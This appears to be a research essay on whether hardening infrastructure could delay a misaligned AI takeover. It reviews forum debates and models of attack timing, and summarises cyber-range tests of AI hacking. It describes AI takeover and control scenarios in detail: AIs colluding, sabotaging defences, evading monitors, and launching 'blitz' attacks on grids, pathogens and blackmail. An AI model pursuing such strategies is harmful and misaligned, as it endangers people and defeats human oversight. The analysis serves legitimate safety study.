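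Davidson then proposed a test. Suppose the company's employees want better defences to protect their own lives, so they ask the AI for its fifty most promising projects and separately ask human experts for fifty of their own. If the AI left out an excellent idea that the experts included, that is some evidence that the AI is misaligned. Davidson admitted that the company was unlikely to go to so much trouble, and that it was unclear how much the test would help if it did.

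Kokotajlo answered with a comparison to OpenAI. He wrote that the public doesn't want OpenAI to gain enormous unaccountable power, and that outside experts could list the ten best ways to prevent it. He thought it quite plausible that OpenAI was doing none of them, yet nobody was making much fuss about this, and he doubted that a fuss would work. He expected the AI company's employees to have the same difficulty. Some would conclude that the AI was evil and others that it merely had different priorities, and the suspicious ones would never persuade enough colleagues to shut it down.

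Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought the comparison understated the employees' power. A few charities may have little influence on OpenAI, but he expected pressure from the American government and most of civil society to have a substantial effect. The employees control their AI's training, so if they all backed the test, they would be more like the government than the charities. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI and worried about China and terrorists, with perhaps a few suspicious people lower down. Davidson's test therefore has a real chance of working if a company's leaders are suspicious enough to act on the result, but very little chance in the company that *AI 2027* describes.

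The test also reveals a missing idea only if human experts can think of it, and it might miss a flaw in a defence that appears on both lists. Viliam, a commenter on the same page, imagined an AI that invents a deadly virus and then supplies filters that stop every virus except that one. People can check a simple defence without trusting its designer, though checking a million lines of software is much harder. To check a filter, a laboratory can blow harmless particles of many sizes at it and count how many get through.

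Formal verification might help with the software, since a person can check a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. Thane Ruthenis, who argued in the same discussion that people can't make safe bargains with a superintelligence, thought even this would fail. He expected the AI to exploit bugs in the program that checks the proof, or to give people a tool whose purpose they would predictably misunderstand. Engineers can reduce the risk of exploitable bugs by keeping the proof-checking program small and writing it before any such AI exists. This does less to prevent misunderstanding, because a proof can be sound even when the specification is wrong.

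Defences that people finish early are safer for the same reason. A future AI can't have sabotaged the design of a filter or program completed years earlier, although it could still interfere with later repairs and updates. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, Buterin wrote in October 2026 that the world needs all possible time to review old code and formally verify new code before the most powerful cyberattacks arrive. He was discussing cyberattacks in general, but this also applies to corrupted defences. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that early work could go far enough. They say weak AIs can patch superficial flaws, but an AI able to rebuild the whole internet so that a superintelligence found no gap would almost surely be dangerous itself. That is a strong objection to relying on a perfect internet, but it matters less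 if the aim is only fewer gaps and a slower attack.

The argument is weaker if some of the best AIs are on the human side. Demski doubted that more companies would achieve this, because even hundreds would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. Finnveden added that several misaligned AIs might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people, since a single defector could expose all the others. People could offer it a reward backed by courts and contracts, while the other AIs would have trouble making believable promises because they would be planning to break the law.

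Finnveden favoured trying such deals but didn't expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. An AI that wanted a very large share of future resources would probably not get a credible offer from humans. And if one AI accused another, people might be unable to tell which was lying once both were far more intelligent than humans. Davidson conceded that superintelligences would eventually become competent enough to strike useful deals, and that people might well fail to do so. But he thought a few people could make an attractive offer to an AI with modest wants. The AIs therefore couldn't be sure that all their allies would keep quiet about a weakness in the world's defences.

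### Surviving without winning

Kokotajlo agrees that defences like Buterin's might prevent a sudden, total victory by a superintelligence. But he says that even if they kept France's electricity on through a cyberattack, France would then have to beat the AI's huge army of robots and drones, built in the United States and China, whose economies would by then be far larger and more advanced than any other.

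If the new industrial zones make a million robots a month, as in the scenario, a year of successful resistance gives the AI another twelve million. If only one in a hundred is built to fight, that adds 120,000 fighting machines, and the AI can add as many again the next year. The French armed forces have roughly 200,000 people on active duty. Holding out helps France only if something improves its position faster than the new robots weaken it.

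AIs could defeat humans through numbers alone, even if they were no more intelligent. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first AI of roughly human ability could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces. The copies would have no bodies at first, but they could earn money, recruit people and build equipment. Karnofsky thinks that if the AIs worked together, spreading them among many companies and governments wouldn't create a balance of power that protected humans, because the outcome would depend on the total strength of the AIs against that of the humans.

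Buterin responds with his condition that physical security stay decentralized, which Finnveden took to mean that the AI might not control one united army even in the United States. Finnveden doubted that police forces with their own AI could resist the national army, but he thought the government might buy military AI from several companies so that different units ran on different systems. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could arm itself safely even if all of one company's AIs were misaligned, but he didn't expect it to. He thought that doing so would lose time in the race with China, that the government would already have decided the AIs were safe, and that the AIs would be lobbying against the plan with superhuman skill.

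A country can sometimes deter an attack even if it would lose the war. France has nuclear weapons, and if its communications survived a cyberattack, it could threaten the factories and data centres the AI depends on. This is a version of Buterin's point about deterrence, and it makes hardened communications valuable even to a country that couldn't win. Deterrence can also protect the AI. Karnofsky expects an AI headquarters to acquire enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The AI could then keep building while neither side attacked.

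So Kokotajlo's argument allows for delay, perhaps a long one, but the delay helps only defenders who can use it, for instance to find allies, build their own weapons or discover how to make a trustworthy AI. A country that only kept its hospitals and power stations running would still lose in the end, though its people would live longer than without the defences.

### Defences that nobody builds

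All four arguments assume that people have at least tried to defend themselves. Yudkowsky doubted this in a comment under the repost, written before he had read Buterin's essay. He challenged the hope that if AI improves gradually, defensive AI will always stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots, and why nobody had built it before the first cases. He added that even the COVID-19 pandemic didn't lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious, let alone invest heavily in defences against the next pandemic.

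He and Soares develop the example in *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the supplement. Experts had warned about laboratory leaks before 2020, and researchers still disagree about whether one started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that one did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, since few scientists do them and the benefits have been negligible. Yet in August 2025 the research continued largely unrestricted worldwide, although the American government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the pandemic may even have made a ban harder by politicizing the subject.

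The example is better evidence about bans than about defences. Governments failed to restrict the research, but they spent billions of dollars on COVID-19 vaccines, and regulators approved the first ones within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. The vaccines show that people can build a defence quickly once they are frightened and know what they face. They give less reason for optimism about air filters and sensors, which have to be in place before the attack.

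Shocks have sometimes changed institutions more deeply. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet satellite that shook American confidence in the country's scientific lead. The United States founded NASA the following year. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe how NASA learned from the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, and later succeeded in six of its seven moon-landing missions. They think this was possible because the engineers understood the rocket well enough to trace the fault, whereas AI companies can't yet trace a model's bad behaviour to its cause in the same way.

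They also mention the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an excuse. A disaster caused by a weaker AI might similarly lead to better defences or a ban on superintelligence, but they expect this only if people in government already have the plans and are ready to use them.

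## The view that delay depends on how far ahead the attacker is

The two sides may each be right about a different kind of attacker. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher commenting under *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, wrote that the essay's defences apply to AGI but not really to a superintelligence that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He called them a stopgap that would make people safer for months or years, and thought they might be crucial during that time. Otto Barten, who co-wrote the essay, noted that people imagine AIs with very different levels of power, and suggested that they might agree about defence if they first settled on one scenario.

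On this view, what hardening can achieve depends on the gap in ability between the attacker and the defenders, including any AIs on the defenders' side. The attacker might be about as capable as a person but running in many copies, somewhat more capable than any person, or far more capable. Only the last is a superintelligence in the full sense, but it would probably develop from weaker AIs, so people would have to survive those first.

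### Many copies at about human level

Hundreds of millions of AIs of ordinary human ability could do enormous damage, but people could understand what they were doing. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the central difficulty in restricting a more advanced AI is "superhuman strategies", which are plans that people could not have thought of beforehand or could not recognise as hostile while the AI was carrying them out. If people can recognise every hostile plan an AI can make, they only have to watch closely and act quickly enough to stop them.

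Hardening makes monitoring more effective because it adds steps to an attack. Suppose that inspectors check one in a thousand of an AI's actions at random, and that they always recognise any hostile action they check and stop the attack. If the AI needs five hostile actions to escape, it has a 99.5 per cent chance of succeeding. If hardening raises that number to a thousand, the chance falls to about 37 per cent. This assumes that inspectors respond in time, but an AI that carried out all thousand actions within a few minutes might finish before they did.

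Delay could achieve most in this case, because the defenders can use AIs as good as the attacker's. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs are too weak to overpower people, given the precautions people have taken, but strong enough to help greatly with research and security. Hardening enlarges the sweet spot, because an AI that could overwhelm an unprepared world might still be safe to use in a prepared one. People could then use its work to prepare for its successors.

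An AI's abilities are likely to be uneven, which is the main complication for this view. It might plan no better than a competent manager but write malicious software better than any human, and people might then fail to recognise that part of its attack.

### Attacking too early

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an early misaligned AI might attempt a long shot, even though an AI that expected to grow stronger would seem to have good reason to stay quiet until it could win. If its makers are about to shut it down and it wants to survive, a small chance of success is better than none. It might also misunderstand its situation and pursue some goal well short of controlling the world, or it might overestimate its chances. The essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model facing replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance, rather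 than wait to be certain.

The essay calls this kind of attack a "blitz". The AI would be superhuman at a few things, such as hacking, but only about as good as people at long-term planning. It would not have years to win trust and build factories, so it would exploit existing weaknesses. It might attack power grids, banks and communications at the same time, sabotage a nuclear reactor, direct the synthesis of a known pathogen or blackmail people on a large scale. In the resulting chaos it would try to survive, then use payment or threats to get people to build robots for it.

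Hardening is most useful against a blitz. Governments and companies already know about these weaknesses, and an attack that was already unlikely to succeed may need only a little more resistance to fail. A failed attempt would also show everyone that the danger was real, though it could still kill a great many people. But the defences would have to stop the attack itself, because an AI facing deletion has little to lose and is hard to deter. They would also have to be ready early, since an AI that gambles as soon as it can could attack before a ten-year programme of fitting air filters is finished.

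### Somewhat better than people

If an AI were somewhat more capable than any person, it could make plans that people would not anticipate, but it could also make mistakes and would have to keep secrets. Lifland thought, for example, that it would have to hide a reliable test for misalignment. Hardening could still delay this attacker by months or years, particularly if it had to build something. But people would increasingly need help from other AIs to find the gaps in their defences and to notice when the attacker was using one.

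Nobody knows how long AI would stay at this level. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander roughly estimates the time between AGI and an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in one year if it controlled resources such as laboratories and factories. He gives a 25 per cent chance that this takes less than two years, a 50 per cent chance of less than ten and a 75 per cent chance of less than fifty. These are one person's guesses, but the range matters for hardening because two years is too short to refit most of the world's buildings or replace its old software, whereas people could do much of this work in ten.

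### Six months behind

Suppose that a trustworthy AI is defending people but reaches each level of ability some time after the attacker. Call this lag *L*. If the attacker needs a time *A* to prepare its attack and the defender needs a time *D* to prepare a defence, the defence is ready first only when

*L* + *D* < *A*.

If the defender starts six months after the attacker, the defence takes a year and the attack takes two years, the defender is ready six months before the attack is complete. If the attack takes only five months, the defender loses before it starts, however quickly it could have worked. Hardening lengthens the attack time, *A*, and installing defences beforehand shortens the defence time, *D*.

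Kokotajlo thought a six-month lag was probably too long, because he expects AI to improve very quickly at this stage. The stronger AI might think of a strategy the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its countermeasures. Tom Davidson replied that six months "seems fine", since it would take years to roll out physical infrastructure on a large scale and years for the AI to take over.

Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout. But at least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, and he thought this unlikely in a race because he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to put a company more than three months behind.

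Much of this disagreement is about how fast the attacker improves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially, their ratios of power stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. For example, if ability doubles every six months, a defender six months behind always has half the attacker's ability. If the doubling time then shrinks to one month, the same lag leaves the defender with one sixty-fourth. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, perhaps from discovering nanotechnology or a way to get a hundred times more computing power. Whoever made such a discovery first could use it to find the other improvements before anyone else.

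Davidson's argument is convincing for attacks that require factories, robots or large stocks of materials, but less so for hacking, persuasion and sabotage, which require little construction. A six-month lag may therefore be tolerable if people have already made these faster attacks difficult, but disastrous otherwise. Slow construction also delays the defenders. If it takes years to build a robot army, it may also take years to put sensors and lamps in the world's buildings, so a defending AI that starts six months late would need people to have begun the work already.

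The defender may also have to obey laws that the attacker ignores. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a hostile AI could spread to any server it could hack and hire people with stolen money. A defensive AI run by a security company might have little authority outside its clients' computers, and one run by the police might have to wait until the attacker committed a crime. Defenders would have some advantages in return, including public credibility and cooperation from the authorities.

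### Whether the AIs would stick together

A second AI of similar ability helps people only if it takes their side. Lukas Finnveden expected misaligned AIs to cooperate with each other, while Davidson thought one might defect to the humans. Their disagreement was partly about what people could offer such an AI. Another commenter, GideonF, gave the example of three AIs that might each get a third of all the resources they could ever reach if they won together. One of them might prefer to help people defeat the other two in exchange for 80 per cent.

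Finnveden agreed that the AIs might not cooperate with one another. But he thought there was less than a 50% chance that people would make a credible offer of a large share, even if it would prevent a takeover. A few individuals could promise a modest AI some Bitcoin, but they could not give it lasting legal rights without a government's support.

Davidson suggested that the AIs might distrust each other's promises, comparing them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after they have overthrown the law. Finnveden answered that the AIs wouldn't have to rely on promises, because they could try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover. Davidson also thought a defector might be able to give people evidence they could understand, such as evidence that another AI had tried to copy itself out of its company's computers. He accepted that the plotters might stick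 to schemes too complicated to expose this way, but doing so would rule out some of their options.

People can also make it risky for an AI guard to conspire with an attacker. Carlsmith suggests sending the guard realistic fake attacks and checking that it reports them. A guard that wants to help a real attacker must either let the fakes through and get caught, or report whatever looks like an attack and risk exposing its ally.

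These measures should work better against AIs that are only somewhat more capable than people. Finnveden expected that blocking every opportunity for collusion would become extremely hard as AIs grew more capable. He thought that if early AIs botched their conspiracies, people would keep making AIs smarter until they no longer did.

### Far beyond people

An AI far more capable than people could be delayed only by physical work it could not avoid, or by other AIs able to oppose it. This raises the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent, where an agent is an AI that pursues its own goals. Carlsmith finds this worryingly plausible but not obviously true.

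If delay depends on how far ahead the attacker is, people need a superintelligent guard, but the guard could cooperate with the AI it is guarding against and the two could take over together. Filters and secure software might still slow an attack, but the delay would be useful only if people had a trustworthy superintelligence by the end of it.

The hypothesis could be false in several ways. A program that finds and repairs software flaws might be superhuman at that one task without having goals. People might be able to verify a protective tool even if an AI had designed it. Many slightly weaker AIs might together match a stronger one, particularly in fields where defending is easier than attacking. If the hypothesis is false, hardening could stop some attacks outright, and a delay would help even people who had no superintelligence of their own.

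Carlsmith expects robust hardening against a superintelligence to require superhuman help of some kind. He hopes people could get this help in stages, using AIs too weak to scheme to help them build and check somewhat stronger ones. He thinks trustworthy AIs that were better than humans could do a great deal to restrict a superintelligence, but he calls relying on AIs that might be conspiring with it "an extremely dicey game". He therefore recommends scepticism towards any plan that depends on cutting off a full superintelligence's options, and thinks that by then people will also need a mature science of giving AIs safe motives. Partly restricting a superintelligence's options might still make an attack less attractive to it.

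### Keeping the gap small

Vitalik Buterin grants that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even partly keeps up, and he concludes that people should prevent such a lead. He thinks this makes it riskier to treat openly available AI models as simply bad, or to help an American laboratory win a race against China, but he doesn't support speeding up the most advanced AI just because its developers share it. Kokotajlo agreed about open models. Another commenter, Yonathan Arbel, was less sure, noting that users already strip the safeguards from many of them.

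Davidson thought Buterin's argument should make people happier about a world in which only one company learns to build a trustworthy AI, since that AI could help defend everyone. He also saw the argument as a reason not to merge all the companies into one project. Kokotajlo agreed that a single dominant AI was not the only option. He wanted international regulation of AGI, which he thought could work even if attackers generally have the advantage, as he believes they do. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), his group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 would also spread power across more companies and countries.

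Kokotajlo had granted that longer timelines give defensive technology more room, but he still doubted that anyone could build it before the gap became too wide. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, continuing to about 2035, in which the misaligned AIs win the trust of companies and governments but still fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck explaining who could build the loyal AI assistants before Agent-5 was able to interfere.

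## How much calendar time a higher cost buys

Davidson thought people could tolerate being six months behind a hostile AI, and Kokotajlo thought they probably couldn't. To judge between them, we need to know how long an attack takes to become possible and how long it then takes to carry out. Hardening can lengthen both periods, but nobody can tell from "ten times harder" how many days or months defenders gain.

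Three simple models help convert a higher cost of attack into time. A growth model estimates how long an attack is postponed, a speed model estimates how long the attack takes, and a lowest-cost-route model estimates how much of either gain remains when the attacker has alternatives. The models use round numbers made up for illustration. Tests of current AI systems can supply some of the real values, but only indirectly, because none of those systems is a superintelligence.

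### An attacker that keeps improving

Suppose that the hardest attack an AI can manage doubles in difficulty every *T* months. If hardening makes a certain attack *k* times harder, the AI needs log₂(*k*) more doublings before it can carry the attack out, so the defenders gain

*T* × log₂(*k*) months.

The term log₂(*k*) is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to *k*. It is 1 for a twofold increase, 3 for an eightfold increase and about 3.3 for a tenfold one. Making an attack ten times harder therefore postpones it by about 13 months if the doubling time is four months, and by a little under ten months if the doubling time is 89 days.

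The delay grows much more slowly than the difficulty of the attack. Making an attack a hundred times harder instead of ten times harder gains only another 13 months, and so does going from a hundred to a thousand. If defenders have to spend in proportion to the difficulty, the second of these steps costs about ten times as much as the first. A few defences, such as longer encryption keys, avoid this problem because strengthening them costs almost nothing.

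A single improvement in defense delays an attack by a fixed amount of time, after which the attack becomes feasible anyway. To keep it infeasible permanently, defenders would have to make it eight times harder every year if the doubling time is four months, and about seventeen times harder if it is 89 days.

Researchers measure the length of the tasks an AI can complete, in hours of work for a skilled person, because they can't measure the difficulty of an attack directly. The growth model therefore assumes that difficulty rises in proportion to task length, so a defence that makes an attack take a person ten times as long also makes it ten times harder for an AI. If the extra work is dull and an AI gets through it quickly, the attack may be only twice as hard for the AI, and the defenders gain four months instead of 13. They gain more than 13 months if the extra work requires something AI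 does badly.

The model also assumes that the attacker is limited by ability rather than money. If an attack that is ten times harder only needs ten times as much computation, an attacker that can afford the computation doesn't have to wait.

The gain shrinks if growth speeds up. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. A tenfold increase in difficulty still gains almost 12 months, but a thousandfold increase gains 26 months instead of 40, and a millionfold increase gains 35 instead of 80. Defenders never gain as much as 40 months, however hard they make the attack, because the doublings become so short that any number of them fit into that time. No real trend could continue like this for ever, but even a short period of it would reduce the time that hardening gains. If AIs took over AI research, as they do in *AI 2027*,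 and the doubling time fell to two weeks, a tenfold increase in difficulty would gain less than seven weeks.

### Measured doubling times

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit that gives AI models software and research tasks and compares them with skilled people. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) put this at about three and a half minutes for early versions of GPT-4 and at 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

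Part of the speed-up since 2024 comes from the choice of tasks. METR found a doubling time of 109 days for the same period on its older set of tasks, so switching to the new set alone cuts the time bought by a tenfold increase in difficulty by about two months. The individual estimates are also rough. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 ranges from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

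The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they can hack. Its main set of tasks asks models to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems, and it tracks the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth.

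AISI also recalculated METR's results at the 80 per cent level and found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or four months with Mythos Preview included. Under the growth model, these doubling times give the following delays.

| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Delay from making an attack ten times harder |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 27 months |
| Software, since 2019 | 196 days | 21 months |
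| Hacking, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 16 months |
| Software, since 2023 | 131 days | 14 months |
| Software at 80 per cent success, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 14 months |
| Software, since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |

The two longest delays are based on older or slower trends, so ten to sixteen months is a fairer range for an attacker that improves at the recent pace. That would be enough time to repair a lot of software, but not to refit most of the world's buildings.

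Even the recent figures may be out of date, because the tests have become too easy for the models. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes only 12 hours. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because without the limit the models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. An attacker would have no reason to accept such a limit, so it would be more capable than the trend suggests.

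AISI calls its curve an imperfect model and not a prediction. Applying it to a superintelligence means extrapolating much further than AISI does, from tasks that take a person half a day to a campaign that might take a large organisation many years.

### Thinking time and physical time

Once an attack is feasible, the attacker still has to carry it out. If *P* is the time its physical steps take, *H* the thinking it requires, measured in human time, and *s* the attacker's speed of thought relative to a person's, the attack takes

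*P* + *H*/*s*.

Buterin quoted a figure from *AI 2027* of 2400 times human speed. At that speed, an attacker does ten years of human thinking in about a day and a half. If the attack also needs 30 days of physical work, it takes about 31.5 days. A defence that makes the attacker think ten times as much adds about 14 days, while one that doubles the physical work adds 30.

The comparison reverses at a lower speed. At 200 times human speed, which *AI 2027* assumes for Agent-5 in a footnote, ten years of thought take 18 days, and requiring ten times as much thinking adds more than five months. But that delay assumes a single thinker. A hundred copies that divided the work perfectly would do a century of thinking in under two days. They probably couldn't divide it perfectly, since some ideas depend on earlier ones, but an attacker with hundreds of thousands of copies doesn't need to divide the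 work very well.

Some purely digital defences also belong under physical time, because they impose delays that faster thinking can't shorten. They work like a time lock, which keeps a bank vault shut until a set hour however clever the burglar is. A bank can hold every large transfer for a day, and a data centre can limit how fast data leaves the building, as OpenBrain does in the scenario. Such delays cost very little to build. They fail if the attacker can change the clock or persuade an official to make an exception, so they are most useful where the AI doesn't already run the system.

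The gain from physical defences depends on whether the attacker can shorten the physical steps. Suppose the 30 days consist of ten experiments of three days each. If the experiments are independent, an attacker with ten laboratories can finish them all in three days. If each depends on the result of the last, more laboratories don't help. The attacker might still need fewer experiments if it designs them better or understands the subject well enough to replace some with computer simulations. It might also buy equipment it would otherwise have to build, or have people do the work beforehand for some innocent reason.

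A defence that only adds more of the same work may therefore gain little time against an attacker with many robots. Defenders would do better to add steps that have to happen in order, or a process that extra robots can't speed up, such as growing cells or setting concrete. An AI can look for cells that grow faster or concrete that sets faster, but thinking harder won't speed up the cells or concrete it already has.

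People disagree by a factor of a hundred or more about how much physical work a takeover requires. One view is that an AI can't safely kill or drive away the people who keep it running until it has replaced them, because power stations need fuel and repairs, and factories need parts from all over the world. An AI that struck too early might lose its electricity within weeks. On this view, it first has to build, or quietly take control of, an industry that can run without people, which would take months or years even with very good plans.

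The opposing view is that the AI could run for a long time on what people left behind. Solar panels and computer chips can last for decades, and a modest number of robots could collect and repair them. The AI might not need new chips for years, especially if it kept finding ways to run on fewer. When it did need them, it could build a simpler, less efficient supply chain than today's, which companies designed to be cheap, not to work without people. If it could develop tiny machines that copied themselves from common materials, it would hardly need a supply chain at all, although developing them would presumably take experiments.

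A defence that lengthens the physical work of a takeover by half gains a year if that work would have taken two years, but only two weeks if it would have taken a month. *AI 2027* assumes that AIs can work five times as fast as wartime industry, so an obstacle that would have delayed wartime industry by ten months would delay the AIs by two. A fivefold speed-up shortens a delay far less than a 2400-fold one, so physical obstacles look like the better choice for defenders even if the attacker can get through them considerably faster.

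### When the attacker can choose the cheapest route

Suppose that an attacker can reach its goal by breaking into a network, which takes 10 units of effort, bribing an official, which takes 12, or making a pathogen, which takes 40. It breaks into the network. If defenders raise the effort needed to break in from 10 units to 100, the attacker bribes the official instead, and reaching its goal takes only 2 more units than before.

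In the growth model, with a doubling time of four months, raising the cost of attack from 10 to 12 gains the defenders about one month, though they may believe they have gained 13. If they also raise the cost of bribery to 100, the attacker turns to the pathogen, which costs 40, and the total gain is eight months. As the critics' argument about substitution implies, the defenders gain the full 13 months only if every route costs at least 100, including the routes they haven't thought of.

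Defenders do better when several routes share a step. Suppose the intrusion and the bribe each require 8 units for renting computers under a false name. If stricter identity checks raise the cost of that step to 30, the intrusion costs 32 and the bribe costs 34. This single measure more than triples the attacker's lowest cost, which gives defenders nearly seven more months.

Adding up units like this hides the difference between spending money and risking exposure. Bribing the official might be cheap but risky, since the official could go to the police. An AI that cares more about secrecy than speed might prefer the more expensive pathogen. The attacker also has to find out what each route requires, which may itself be risky.

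### A simulated company with nobody on guard

AISI has tested AI models on whole attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that security specialists use for practice. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about twenty machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network, and the attack has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the network completely. Each stage depends on the ones before it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

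Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April and was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By May, AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in three. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range with an industrial plant that the April version had never completed, in three of ten attempts.

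Each attempt was cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A run cost about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. None of these four models finished The Last Ones, so these prices are for incomplete attempts.

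The cost of a successful attack is harder to establish. *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Mythos Preview at five times the price of Opus per token, which would make a full run cost about $425. If three runs in ten succeed, each successful attack costs about $1,400, and if six in ten succeed, about $700. A human expert paid $100 an hour would charge $2,000 for 20 hours. A defence that made the attack ten times more expensive would deter some petty criminals, but the extra cost wouldn't matter to a superintelligence with stolen money or rented servers.

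The test range had no security staff or defensive software, and the models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The 20 hours, like the minutes on a safe's label, leave out the time an intruder would spend avoiding notice.

The same tests give a rough idea of how long open models take to match closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from four months earlier on the small hacking tasks, and got about as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5 from seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before everyone has the same abilities. At a doubling time of four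 months, a gap of four to seven months gives defenders as much time as making an attack between two and three and a half times harder.

### A hardened network that held for one generation

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research and, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberately planted weaknesses. Its three separate parts have much stronger controls on who can log in and what they can reach. The attacker has to gain administrative control of the research part.

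On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, while for GPT-6.2 Astra it took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The median attack time was therefore almost two-thirds shorter for GPT-6.2 Astra.

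The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, presumably on its fastest run. AISI said that a model had solved the range the first time anyone used it, and that it saw no evidence that the acceleration in hacking ability would slow.

AISI reported the first complete attack on The Last Ones in April and the first on Zero Energy less than eight months later. The second network's extra difficulty therefore delayed success by less than eight months, which at a doubling time of four months corresponds to an attack at most about four times as hard. This estimate is crude because the two networks differ in many ways, and because models may have been able to solve Zero Energy before anyone tried. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the extra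 security stopped one generation of models, even if the next ones got through.

The network's builders also missed a mistake in a router's setup that let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines meant to block them. Specialists had worked on the design for months and the NCSC had helped review it, but they still left a route that was easier than the one they had hardened. Real companies have far more routers to check, with far less time for each.

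However, the defenders had several handicaps. One of the usual Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent updates. The range ran automatic protection on its machines but had no person or AI to respond to alarms. The models' own safeguards against hacking were also off. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or provide evidence that it could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

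Slightly older models had only partial success in another test, which did include some active defences. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines in total. Some of these networks had security software or honeypots, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. The best system, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's programming tool Codex, completed 31.7 per cent of the tasks that involved spreading through a network, and 46.3 per cent when given concrete hints about the weaknesses.

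GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in only three of ten attempts, so the two results are close, though they measure different things. The effect of the hints suggests that an attacker's ignorance of a network helps the defenders, but not much. Liu and colleagues also found that the systems often failed when an attack needed several steps in a row, and that they gave themselves away by touching decoys. But some of the systems altered their attacks to get past the security software on individual machines.

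### Why tedious defences may fail suddenly

The growth model assumes that work that is slow for people is equally slow for an AI. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview gives some reason to doubt this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes about a month of tests in which Mythos Preview looked for unknown flaws in widely used software and tried to turn them into working attacks. In some cases, it took hours to write an attack that professional testers said would have taken them weeks.

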